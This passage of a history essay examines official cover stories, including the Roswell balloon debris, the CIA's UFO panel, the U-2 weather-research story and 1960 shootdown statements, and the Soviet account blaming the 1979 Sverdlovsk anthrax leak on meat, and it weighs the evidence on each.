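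Surveys came much later, in the late 1980s, when the government wanted to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, beside the old test site. Researchers found that many Nevadans did not trust the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work. Those residents had a dispute with the department over the waste as well as the earlier fallout, and without comparable surveys from the 1950s it is impossible to say how much of their distrust came from the fallout.

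## Balloons and spy planes explained as weather research: Project Mogul and the U-2

While the Atomic Energy Commission reassured Americans about its own nuclear tests, the armed forces and the CIA were using high-flying balloons and spy planes to learn about Soviet bombs, aircraft and missiles. People could still see these craft or find the wreckage, so officials often said they were used for weather research. This was a good cover story because meteorologists did send up balloons and aircraft, and few outsiders could check what else was on board. The story did little harm in 1947, when the Army may even have believed it, but in May 1960 it was exposed to the world as false within a week.

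### Project Mogul

In 1947 the United States had no reliable way to detect the Soviet Union's first atomic test when it came, and the Army Air Forces hoped to do so by listening for it. Sound travels more slowly in one layer high in the atmosphere than in the air above and below. Sound waves that stray out of this layer bend back into it, so they can travel thousands of miles. The geophysicist Maurice Ewing, who had found a similar channel in the ocean, suggested that a microphone floating at the right height might pick up a distant nuclear explosion.

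This became Project Mogul. It was Top Secret and had a priority of 1A, according to the Air Force's later *Report on Project Mogul*. The main difficulty was keeping a microphone at one height for hours, because an ordinary weather balloon rises until it bursts. A New York University team tied many balloons together in lines, called trains, that could be more than 600 feet long. Some trains also carried radar reflectors, made of foil-backed paper on wooden sticks, so people on the ground could track them.

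Gildenberg and Loxton (2003) recount in *A Roswell Requiem* that in the summer of 1947 the team was launching test flights from Alamogordo, New Mexico, about 100 miles from Roswell. Gildenberg was a meteorologist who had worked on Mogul. Only the project's purpose was secret, since military weather stations used balloons and reflectors like Mogul's. The Air Force hid that purpose even from some of the team. Charles Moore, one of the engineers, said he did not learn the project's name until the 1990s.

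The first warning of a Soviet bomb came from a simpler method than Mogul's balloons. In September 1949, air filters on an American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test.

### The debris near Roswell

On 14 June 1947 a rancher named W. W. Brazel and his son found a patch of rubber strips, tinfoil, tough paper and sticks northwest of Roswell. Ten days later Kenneth Arnold, a private pilot, reported nine fast, disc-shaped objects near Mount Rainier in Washington State, and newspapers were soon reporting "flying saucers" widely. Brazel heard about them on 5 July and wondered whether he had found the remains of one. Two days later he reported the debris to the sheriff in Roswell, who apparently contacted the Army air base there. Major Jesse Marcel, the base's intelligence officer, went to collect it.

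The Army itself first told the public about a saucer, when the base's press office announced on 8 July that it had recovered a "flying disc". In the next day's papers, Brigadier General Roger Ramey, whose headquarters in Fort Worth, Texas, had examined the debris, said that it came from a weather balloon.

In the *Roswell Daily Record* of 9 July, Brazel said he thought all the material weighed perhaps five pounds. He had seen no metal that might have come from an engine, but there were letters on some of the parts and a good deal of sticky tape, some printed with flowers. He also said he had found two weather balloons on the ranch before and that this object did not resemble either of them.

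That remark makes sense if he had found part of a Mogul train, which had several balloons and reflectors. The engineers later remembered the flowered tape too. A toy manufacturer had made some of their reflectors, using tape it had in stock.

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), searched for official records of the affair in the 1990s and found only two from 1947, which GAO's *Government Records* (1995) describes. One is an FBI message of 8 July relaying a report from Ramey's headquarters that the object was a six-sided disc hanging by a cable from a large balloon, and resembled a weather balloon with a radar reflector. The other is the Roswell base's monthly history, which noted that the base's press office had been busy with questions about a flying disc that "turned out to be a radar tracking balloon".

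Neither record shows that Ramey knew about Mogul. His officers were looking at a balloon and a reflector of a type that weather stations used, so "weather balloon" was a fair description. Some evidence of a cover story appeared a day later, when the Alamogordo newspaper published photographs of a balloon demonstration at the base from which Mogul flew. Moore, who knew of no other balloon group there, said decades later that this looked to him like a story to protect his team's work, but that is one man's inference. The evidence that the Army knowingly deceived people is far weaker for Roswell than for the Trinity test, for which drafts of the false press release survive.

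### The Air Force's explanations of 1994 and 1997

For about thirty years, hardly anyone thought of Roswell as a UFO case. In 1978 Marcel, who had retired, said that the debris had come from a UFO. Charles Berlitz and William Moore published *The Roswell Incident* in 1980, and later books and television programmes added a second crash site, large amounts of strange metal and alien bodies.

Steven Schiff, a congressman from New Mexico, asked the Department of Defense what it knew about the Roswell incident. The department told him that the incident was covered in the records of Project Blue Book, the Air Force's UFO office, which were now in the National Archives. The archives told him that those records did not mention Roswell. Schiff apparently concluded that the department was putting him off, and he asked the GAO to investigate.

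This prompted the Air Force to make its own search. Its 23-page *Report of Air Force Research Regarding the "Roswell Incident"*, released on 8 September 1994, concluded that the debris most likely came from an unrecovered Mogul balloon. The researchers had compared the 1947 descriptions with Mogul's records and interviewed surviving members of the project, as well as the last living person who had picked up debris on the ranch. They found no record of alien bodies or of a cover-up. *Skeptical Inquirer* reprinted much of the report in the Center for Inquiry's *Air Force Report on the Roswell Incident* (1995).

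The Air Force was investigating itself, so its word alone should not settle the matter. But its explanation fits what Brazel told a newspaper at the time. Almost all the evidence for a spacecraft comes from people speaking more than thirty years later, some of them at second or third hand.

The GAO found that the Roswell base's outgoing messages from October 1946 to December 1949 had been destroyed, along with many of its administrative records. The form recording their destruction did not say who had ordered it or on what authority. The chief archivist of the centre that had held the files said that the Air Force had destroyed many records of that period without citing an authority, and the GAO found similar forms for other years. To someone who already suspected a cover-up, however, the missing records looked like proof.

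In 1997 the Air Force published a second report, *The Roswell Report: Case Closed*, by Captain James McAndrew. It again attributed the debris to Mogul, and suggested that witnesses who described bodies had seen the human-shaped dummies that the Air Force dropped from high-altitude balloons to test parachutes. But those drops took place in the 1950s, so the witnesses would have had to misremember the date by years. The Air Force might have done better to say only that nobody had mentioned bodies in 1947.

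### The CIA's hidden UFO panel

The Air Force began collecting UFO reports in 1948, and by 1952 the effort was called Blue Book. That July, radar operators at two airfields near Washington tracked unexplained blips over the capital. Fighter pilots searched and found nothing. The Air Force suggested a temperature inversion, in which warm air lies above cooler air and bends radar beams so that they return false echoes. Civil aviation officials later confirmed that such echoes were quite common, so the weather explanation was probably true in this case.

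According to *CIA's Role in the Study of UFOs, 1947-90* (Haines, 1997), a history written from the agency's own files, CIA officials also worried about UFO reports, mainly because the Soviet Union might use them to set off a panic or to flood the American air warning system with false sightings just before a real attack. In August 1952 Edward Tauss, who led the agency's first review, advised it to hide its interest because the public would take that interest as confirmation that UFOs existed.

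In January 1953 the CIA brought together five scientists under the physicist H. P. Robertson. They spent 12 hours over four days reviewing UFO case histories. They watched a film from Utah and concluded that the bright objects in it were seagulls reflecting the sun. They found no sign of a threat or of extraterrestrial craft. They recommended a campaign to reassure the public through schools, business clubs, advertising and possibly the Disney company, and wanted the government to watch private UFO groups for subversive activity.

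The CIA classified the report and forbade any mention that it had sponsored the panel. This secret had little to do with technology, and the agency went on guarding it long after it had leaked:

- In 1956 Edward Ruppelt, a former head of Blue Book, revealed that the panel had existed. The CIA then prepared a public version of the report with its own name removed.
- In March 1958 Donald Keyhoe, a retired Marine officer who wrote popular books about UFOs, said on television that the CIA had sponsored the panel. The agency would not confirm it.
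- In 1966 the television programme *CBS Reports* disclosed the CIA's involvement. The agency still refused to declassify the full report, and told the Air Force it was "most anxious" to avoid more publicity.
- In 1976 a CIA official wrote to William Spaulding, who ran a small UFO group, that the agency had not studied UFOs at any time before or after the panel. Haines calls the official "ill informed".

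Spaulding's group sued under the Freedom of Information Act. CIA staff found 355 documents, including an old file under a secretary's desk, and released all but 57 in December 1978. The papers showed fairly little interest in UFOs after 1953. *The New York Times* nevertheless reported that they confirmed intensive government concern, and the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, asked his staff, "Are we in UFOs?" The panel's findings were no longer secret by then. A University of Colorado study for the Air Force had printed a detailed account of its meetings in 1969, with minor deletions, and the CIA had given Spaulding the panel's report after he requested it in 1975.

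### Misleading replies to Leon Davidson

The case of Leon Davidson, a chemical engineer, shows how a small secret could produce a series of false statements. In 1955 two elderly sisters in Chicago, Mildred and Marie Maier, said they had recorded a coded message from space during a radio programme. CIA officers collected a copy of the tape. The agency's scientists analysed it and heard only Morse code from an American radio station.

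Two years later Davidson spoke to the sisters, who remembered a Mr Walker from the Air Force. Dewelt Walker in fact worked for the CIA. Davidson wrote to him, and then to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, asking who Walker was and what the message said. According to Haines, the replies went as follows:

1. The CIA wrote that another government agency had analysed the tape. The CIA had done so itself.
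2. The Air Force wrote that Walker "was and is an Air Force Officer". It added, correctly, that the recording was Morse code from a licensed American station.
3. A CIA officer wearing an Air Force uniform met Davidson in New York and told him that no "super agency" was involved.
4. The same officer telephoned to say that officials had destroyed the tape and the notes to save file space.

Davidson answered that the officer and his agency, "whichever it was", were behaving like a corrupt trade union destroying evidence against itself. The CIA then decided not to contact him again.

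Davidson had received a truthful answer to the most important question, but the false answers that came with it gave him good reason to doubt it. By 1958 he believed that US government activities had caused the flying saucer sightings of the past decade. This was wrong as a general theory, but Haines remarks that Davidson was "closer to the truth than he suspected", because the CIA was by then flying an aircraft that people mistook for a UFO.

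### How a spy plane could glow after sunset

President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the U-2 in late 1954. Lockheed built the plane, a light jet with very long wings, for the CIA to photograph the Soviet Union from above the reach of fighters and missiles. It made its first test flights in August 1955 at Groom Lake in Nevada, now better known as Area 51.

*The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), the agency's own history of the aircraft, describes a programme that needed small deceptions from the beginning. The "U" stood for "utility", a category Air Force officers chose to hide the plane's reconnaissance role. When Lockheed ordered from a firm whose altimeters stopped at 45,000 feet and asked for ones marked up to 80,000, CIA security staff produced a story about experimental rocket planes.

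People could still see the aircraft. Most airliners of the time flew between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, and hardly anyone thought a pilot could fly above 60,000. The first U-2s were also bare silver, so in the early evening an airline pilot already in darkness might look up and see a fiery object far overhead.

The effect follows from the curve of the Earth. From a height *h*, the horizon lies below the horizontal by an angle *d*, given by

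cos *d* = *R* / (*R* + *h*),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 20.9 million feet. At 20,000 feet the angle is about 2.5 degrees, and at 60,000 feet it is about 4.3 degrees. An aircraft stays in sunlight until the Sun has sunk below the horizontal by that angle. Near the equinox, at Nevada's latitude, the Sun sinks by about 0.2 degrees a minute. A U-2 at 60,000 feet would therefore stay lit for about 22 minutes after sunset on the ground, and for about nine minutes after an airliner beneath it had passed into shadow. (These figures ignore the bending of sunlight by the air, which lengthens both times a little.) Before sunrise the same thing happens in reverse.

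Sunlight that has skimmed the Earth's surface has lost much of its blue, so the glow would have been orange or red. The U-2's wings were about 80 feet across, and from 40,000 feet below they would have covered roughly a fifth of the Moon's apparent width. An observer could have seen a bright streak or point but could hardly have recognised it as an aeroplane.

According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, Blue Book's investigators regularly asked the U-2 project's staff in Washington to check UFO reports against the aircraft's flight logs. If a U-2 had been in the right place at the right time, the investigators could cross the report off their list, but they could not tell the witness why. Haines adds that they attributed such sightings to natural phenomena such as ice crystals and temperature inversions. He writes that the secret flights led the Air Force to make "misleading and deceptive statements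 to the public". In his view, these statements were perhaps justified but added to later theories of a cover-up.

Such a reply was worse for an airline pilot than no reply, because the pilot had accurately reported a real object and the Air Force answered that it was an illusion caused by the atmosphere. But neither history quotes a letter of this kind, so it is hard to tell how many people received one.

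### Did spy planes cause over half of UFO reports?

Pedlow and Welzenbach also claimed that flights by the U-2 and its faster CIA successor, OXCART, accounted for more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s. Haines repeated the claim in 1997, *The New York Times* reported it, and the CIA revived it on social media in 2014. It was still in the news in November 2026, in IBTimes UK's *UFO Expert Mark Rodeghier Questions Air Force Secrecy*.

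The evidence for this claim is thin. In their footnote, Pedlow and Welzenbach cite only information from James Cunningham, who had managed the U-2 programme day to day. Haines cited their book and added that John Parangosky, who had run OXCART's daily affairs, confirmed the claim by telephone in 1994. The claim therefore rests on two officials' memories of events about thirty years earlier, and neither history gives the number of UFO reports that matched flights. Both men would have known about the flights, but analysing UFO reports was not their job.

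Robert Friend, an Air Force officer who led Blue Book from about 1958 to early 1963, was in a better position to know. When Mark Rodeghier of the Center for UFO Studies, a private research group, asked him about the claim, Friend replied, "Absolutely not true," according to the sceptical writer Robert Sheaffer on his blog, Bad UFOs. Friend said that Blue Book had not received more reports from pilots and air traffic controllers after the U-2 began flying, and that he could not recall any report caused by a U-2. He was also an old man relying on memory, and he had joined Blue Book about three years after the first flights. But if his staff had been tracing half their cases to the CIA, he would surely have remembered it.

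Blue Book's yearly totals support Friend. They peaked at 1,501 reports in 1952, three years before the U-2 first flew. There were 487 reports in 1954, 545 in 1955 and 670 in 1956, a rise but not the "tremendous increase" the CIA history describes. The total jumped to 1,006 in 1957, but many of those reports came in the weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, when people were watching the sky.

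The geometry also counts against the claim. A U-2 could glow in a dark sky only for a short time around dawn and dusk, because later at night it was in the Earth's shadow. By day it might occasionally glint. But people reported UFOs at all hours, in many shapes and often close to the ground. The CIA later painted its U-2s black, which would have made them even harder to see.

Pedlow and Welzenbach were plainly wrong to write in the same passage that letters about the U-2 "led to" Blue Book. Haines's account shows that the project was already running in 1952. Richelson, who obtained a fuller version of their history in 2013, warned that it, like any other historical work, might contain errors.

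Perhaps the claim is a garbled version of a more modest statement. In a Metabunk forum thread started by a member called NorCal Dave, one contributor suggested that the officials had meant half of the *unexplained* reports, and another that half of the spy planes had been mistaken for UFOs. These are guesses, but either would be easier to believe. Some U-2 flights very probably did cause UFO reports, but nobody has shown that they caused most of them.

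If the flights explained only a few reports, the Air Force had fewer occasions to mislead witnesses. By claiming that the flights explained over half of the reports, the CIA has probably exaggerated how much it and the Air Force deceived the public.

### The camera balloons of 1956

Basing the U-2 abroad required a full cover story, beyond the few false explanations needed to test it at home. While the CIA was preparing one, the Air Force damaged the most obvious choice, weather research. In early 1956, the Air Force's Project GENETRIX released 516 camera-carrying balloons from Western Europe to drift across the Soviet Union and China. The Air Force said the balloons were doing weather research connected with the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme.

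The winds carried many of the balloons too far south, and others came down early or were intercepted by Soviet fighters. The Air Force recovered only 46 of the camera packages, 34 of which had useful photographs. The Soviet government collected many of the rest and displayed them to the world's press in Moscow, where the downward-pointing cameras made the weather research explanation hard to defend.

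Eisenhower decided that the photographs were not worth the protests and stopped the project. On 7 February Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Moscow that the United States would release no more "weather research" balloons, but he did not apologise or give up the cover story.

The balloons did help the U-2. American radar stations tracked them and obtained the best record yet of high-altitude winds. By chance, a steel bar in each balloon's rigging was 91 centimetres long, which matched the wavelength of a Soviet radar. The bar resonated when the radar's pulses hit it, allowing American and allied operators to locate several radar sets they had not known about.

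### The U-2's weather story

In February 1956, Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project, began work on a cover story for its overseas bases. He chose high-altitude weather research for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the civilian research agency that became NASA in 1958. NACA's senior official, Hugh Dryden, had to approve the plan, as did several parts of the Air Force.

On 7 May NACA announced that a new Lockheed aircraft would study the jet stream, clouds, temperature, wind and cosmic rays at heights up to 55,000 feet. The plane could fly about 15,000 feet higher. The first CIA unit to go abroad called itself the 1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional. The story was partly true, because U-2s carried weather instruments on some flights and NACA published some of the results.

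Bissell also wanted a plan in case an aircraft was lost over hostile territory, so that his staff would be "prepared for the worst in a really orderly fashion". They drafted statements for various cases, including one in which the Soviet Union captured the pilot, and even then the government was to keep to the weather story.

At a meeting on 21 June 1956, two of the president's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, proposed instead that if a U-2 came down, the United States should admit the flights and say it was making them "to guard against surprise attack". Bissell's group put the idea aside for further thought but never considered it again, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach.

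Officials found it easy to put off because they did not expect to need it. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, recalled that the CIA had told the president that a U-2 would almost certainly break up and that no pilot would survive. Yet in December 1956 a pilot fell out of a disintegrating U-2 over Arizona at 28,000 feet and landed unhurt. The explosive charge on board was only large enough to wreck the camera, and tightly rolled film is hard to destroy. Lockheed's chief designer, Kelly Johnson, later took film from a completely burned-out aircraft and still got usable pictures from it.

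### What Soviet radar already knew

The CIA had also told Eisenhower that Soviet radar might not detect the U-2 at all, or would pick up only vague signs of it. That belief came from a 1952 study of old Soviet radars and from tests with American ones, which turned out to be less effective than newer Soviet sets. In May 1956 the agency's scientific office concluded that "detection can therefore be assumed", although it doubted that the Soviet Union could track the aircraft consistently. The 1956 study made little impression on the people running the project.

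Radar operators in Eastern Europe detected the first U-2 mission, on 20 June 1956, though they misread its height as 42,000 feet. The first flight over the Soviet Union followed on 4 July, and within a week Moscow had sent a protest note. From then on the Soviet leadership knew that American aircraft were crossing its territory, but it could not shoot them down and did not want to make that public.

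For nearly four years, the weather story hid the flights mainly from citizens of the United States and of the countries that hosted the aircraft, who knew less than the Soviet government did. In Congress, Dulles's CIA had told two senators and two members of the House of Representatives. The story was still of some use against Moscow, because it let both governments avoid a public quarrel as long as neither described the flights openly. That arrangement could last only until the Soviet Union had evidence of the flights that it could show in public.

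### The shootdown and the statements of May 1960

On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan to cross the Soviet Union from south to north and land in Norway. It was a public holiday with little other air traffic, and Soviet radar was tracking him before he reached the border. Near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, a missile exploded just behind his aircraft at 70,500 feet. Another missile in the same salvo hit a Soviet fighter that was trying to intercept him. Powers could not reach the switches for the explosive charge. He parachuted down among farmers, who handed him over to officials.

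In Washington, CIA officials knew only that Soviet radar operators had stopped tracking the flight. They assumed that Powers was dead and adapted the weather story. In the new version, the flight began at Adana, in Turkey, to hide Pakistan's part in it. The story also included a radio message about oxygen trouble, so that if the Soviets produced wreckage, NASA could say that the pilot had fainted and the plane had drifted across the border.

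| Date in May | What American officials told the public | What they knew, or had good reason to know |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | The Adana base commander, and then NASA, said that a weather plane was missing in Turkey after its pilot reported oxygen trouble | The CIA had sent it to photograph the Soviet Union and had written the story to explain any wreckage |
| 5 | NASA and the State Department said that the pilot had become lost on a routine flight near the Caucasus | Premier Nikita Khrushchev had just announced that Soviet forces had shot down a spy plane near Sverdlovsk, more than 1,000 miles from there |
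| 6 | The State Department's spokesman, Lincoln White, said that there had been no deliberate attempt to enter Soviet airspace, and never had been | U-2s had been flying over the Soviet Union since July 1956 |
| 7 | The State Department admitted that a spy flight had probably taken place, but said that nobody in Washington had authorised it | Eisenhower personally authorised all flights over the Soviet Union |
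| 9 | Secretary of State Christian Herter said that the president had approved such flights in general, because of the danger of surprise attack | This was largely true |
| 11 | Eisenhower took full responsibility and left open whether the flights would continue | Four days earlier he had approved advice to end provocative intelligence operations against the Soviet Union |

Khrushchev set a trap on 5 May by saying nothing about the pilot. He expected the Americans to keep lying as long as they thought Powers was dead. The American ambassador in Moscow cabled the same day that the pilot might be alive, but the warning arrived too late to stop that day's statement. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted to spying. The Americans changed their account that evening, which made things worse in one respect, because it replaced a false weather story with a suggestion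 that the president did not control his own spy planes. Allen Dulles offered to resign and take the blame, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want to give that impression.

In his statement of 9 May, Herter made almost exactly the argument that Killian and Land had offered four years earlier, but by then it looked like an excuse. If the government had made that argument on 5 May, Khrushchev would have had a captured pilot and a wrecked aircraft but no American lie to expose.

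An early admission would also have caused problems. Turkey, Pakistan and Norway had allowed the flights on the understanding that they would stay secret, and openly claiming a right to fly over the Soviet Union might have angered Khrushchev even more. But officials could also have said nothing. Khrushchev had not yet spoken when NASA put out its story on 3 May, and announcing only that an aircraft was missing would have left them free to respond to whatever he produced.

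### After the weather story

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Paris on 16 May. Khrushchev insisted on speaking first and demanded an apology. Eisenhower replied that the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he refused to apologise, and the summit ended. No one can know how much it would have achieved otherwise. Khrushchev's grievance was mostly about the flight itself, but the false statements made it harder for Eisenhower to recover.

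Japan, where U-2s were also based, asked the United States in July to remove them. NASA had lent its name to the cover story and now had to repair its reputation. It wanted other countries to cooperate in its space programme, so it needed them to accept that American tracking stations and scientific aircraft were what they appeared to be. At a meeting on 31 May, NASA agreed to continue the arrangement for the time being, but its administrator, Keith Glennan, thought it should disengage "as rapidly as possible". That summer NASA stopped supporting the claim that U-2s were doing weather research for it.

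Powers spent 21 months in Soviet custody before the two governments exchanged him for the spy Rudolf Abel in February 1962. An American board of inquiry found that he had followed his instructions and told the truth, and Air Force experts agreed that photographs of the wreckage supported his account. But the government kept many of the favourable findings from the public, which had read sensational reports that he had given away secrets or failed in his duty. One senator asked the CIA's new director, John McCone, why he was leaving "a little bit of a cloud" over a man who had done what he was supposed to do. McCone gave the agency's medal to all the other U-2 pilots in 1963, but Powers did not receive his until 1965.

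Eisenhower came to regret the U-2 cover story more than the flight. After leaving office, he told the journalist David Kraslow that he had not realised how much the lie would harm the country.

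## The Soviet Union: an anthrax leak blamed on meat, and rocket launches taken for UFOs

American officials who misled the public about fallout or spy planes had to deal with reporters, members of Congress and, eventually, lawsuits, but Soviet officials controlled the newspapers and the courts, and their secret police could seize hospital records. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. When Soviet citizens reported rocket launches as UFOs, officials mostly left the sightings unexplained.

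### The release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. The bacterium forms spores that can survive in soil for years. People usually catch anthrax through a cut in the skin, and most of these infections heal. Eating infected meat or breathing in spores is far more dangerous, because the bacteria can then spread through the body.

Several countries had worked on anthrax as a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed, banned such weapons but allowed defensive research, including on vaccines. The Soviet government secretly continued its weapons programme. According to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, it built up a huge research organisation, Biopreparat, from the mid-1970s and claimed that the work was civilian.

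On 2 April 1979 a fine cloud of anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology centre in the south of Sverdlovsk. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. In a 1992 documentary, a retired counter-intelligence officer gave a similar account based on intercepted telephone calls. The filter story is probably right, but no official investigation has publicly confirmed it.

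The military did not tell the civilian authorities what had happened, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report carried by the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. The first victims fell ill on 4 April, and doctors did not identify anthrax until 11 April. Most of those who died did so within a few days of their first symptoms. Hospital staff put the bodies in coffins with chlorinated lime, and the city buried them in one section of a cemetery.

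Some of the public health measures that followed were useful whatever the source of the disease. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Others, such as burning uninspected meat at roadblocks, made sense only if meat was the source. A leaflet of 18 April, printed in 20,000 copies, warned residents not to buy meat from private sellers. It mentioned that anthrax could affect the lungs, but explained only how people caught the skin and intestinal forms.

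Many victims did not fall ill until a week or more after the release. If the army had warned them at once, doctors could have started antibiotics before most symptoms appeared, and would probably have saved some lives.

KGB officers took the hospital and public health records and ordered doctors to keep quiet. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, spent months with his colleagues seizing and testing meat. He said "we all understood that this was utter nonsense", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. He was speaking decades later, but he had good reason to doubt the meat explanation at the time, because the pattern of cases suggested a single airborne release.

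### The contaminated meat story

A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany reported the outbreak in January 1980, and in March the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that livestock had caught anthrax naturally and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. TASS, the state news agency, accused Washington of spreading lies to justify an arms race.

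The story had some truth, because sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax. Soviet journals published articles on the animal outbreak, and one reported that a court had sentenced two people for selling meat from sick animals. The two may well have broken the rules, but their case also gave readers someone other than the army to blame.

In April 1988 three Soviet doctors who had worked on the outbreak presented a much fuller version in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. Meselson (1988) set out their account in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They said a plant at Aramil, near Sverdlovsk, had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly and sold it as animal feed from 25 March. Animals fell ill, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat.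 Of the 96 people who caught anthrax, 79 had the intestinal form, and 64 of those died. The doctors showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. They said only one child had caught intestinal anthrax because schools served inspected meat and families saved their own for the adults who did the heaviest work.

### Why Western scientists found it plausible

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, had arranged the visit. The CIA had asked him in 1980 to help examine the evidence, and he had doubted the agency's conclusion that spores had escaped from a laboratory. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, wrote after a trip to Moscow in 1986 that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true".

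Several facts made the meat explanation plausible. Anthrax was common in the region, where a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Doctors can rarely tell inhaled from intestinal anthrax by symptoms alone. Timing seemed to be the strongest argument. Textbooks gave an incubation period of five to seven days, but people in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for six weeks. Meselson explained in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that a cloud passes in a few hours, while bad meat can stay in a refrigerator.

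The American government had also weakened its case. It was right about the laboratory, but some early reports described an explosion and about a thousand deaths. In the same years it accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and Meselson helped to show that the evidence did not support the accusation. Wampler and Blanton (2001) suggest in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that the yellow rain affair probably made him more sceptical about Sverdlovsk. An American physicist, Donald Ellis, had also been living in the city during part of the outbreak and had noticed nothing unusual.

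In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet doctors' account "plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and wrote that more Soviet information might remove any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. He later told Statecraft that he had only been reporting what the doctors said, and regretted not making this clearer. This slightly understates his support for their account, but he also kept asking to go to Sverdlovsk, which was closed to foreigners.

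### How the official story collapsed

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Soviet officials expected questions, and documents that Hoffman published show that in December they decided to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on a natural cause. The next month the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that the matter was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected, saying that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict earlier statements that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the following day.

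Even during glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, officials kept lying, partly because they had lied before. Hoffman concludes that they also deceived one another, and that a May 1990 memorandum gave Gorbachev himself a very selective account of the weapons programme.

Soviet journalists now had more freedom, and in August 1990 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* blamed the military laboratory and called for an official inquiry. Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's president in 1991, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George Bush privately that the laboratory was responsible. In a newspaper interview that May he said the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". When asked why he had kept silent for so long, he said nobody had asked him.

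Yeltsin published no evidence with his statement, and a few months later the chairman of his own disarmament committee expressed doubt that the infection had come from the laboratory. Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had better evidence because they had kept tissue and notes from the autopsies. In March 1993 they and two colleagues published an analysis of 42 cases, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores (Meselson, 1993, *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*). The lymph nodes and surrounding tissue between the lungs had the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

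### Mapping the victims against the wind

The autopsies showed how people had caught the disease but not where the spores had come from. Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992 with a team that included his wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin. Some members returned in August 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where the victims had been during the day in the first week of April. If the spores had come through the air from one place, the victims should have been downwind of it at the same time.

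Without the hospital records, the team had to identify the victims in other ways. A member of parliament gave them a list of 68 dead, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. The team checked the list against gravestones, hospital lists and the pathologists' notes. Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. In the end, the team counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

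They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 people. They placed most daytime workers at work, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three lived in the strip but worked outside it. Of the remaining six, three, including a truck driver, had jobs that could have taken them there.

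Five army reservists narrowed down the date. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at Compound 32, the army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

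With a release on 2 April, the longest incubation period among those who died was 43 days. In 1980 this had seemed impossible, which was the main scientific argument for the meat story. That argument failed because experiments on monkeys, some from the 1950s, had shown that spores could stay alive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

| What the Soviet doctors said in 1988 | What the later studies found |
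|---|---|
| There was no evidence that anyone had inhaled anthrax | The autopsies pointed to inhalation |
| No military personnel caught anthrax | Five reservists died, as did ten people who lived in the two military compounds |
| Workers at a ceramics factory fell ill after buying infected meat there | The factory lay in the strip downwind of Compound 19 |
| Children escaped because their schools served inspected meat | Nobody under 24 appeared among the 77 cases, and the team could not explain why |

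The team also estimated how many spores had escaped. They used a standard model of how the wind spreads and dilutes a cloud. A person doing light work in the factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres downwind, would have inhaled roughly one in every 450 million spores released. About 2 per cent of the people in the shop died. The team assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half of those who inhaled them, and that people differed in susceptibility as widely as monkeys had in a large experiment. On those assumptions, the dose that kills 2 per cent is

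8,000 ÷ 10^(2.05 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 9 spores,

where 2.05 is how many standard deviations the most susceptible 2 per cent lie from the average, and 0.7 is how many standard deviations a tenfold change in dose covers. Nine times 450 million is about 4 billion spores, which would weigh only a few milligrams. With other assumptions about susceptibility, the team got a figure about 150 times higher, or nearly a gram.

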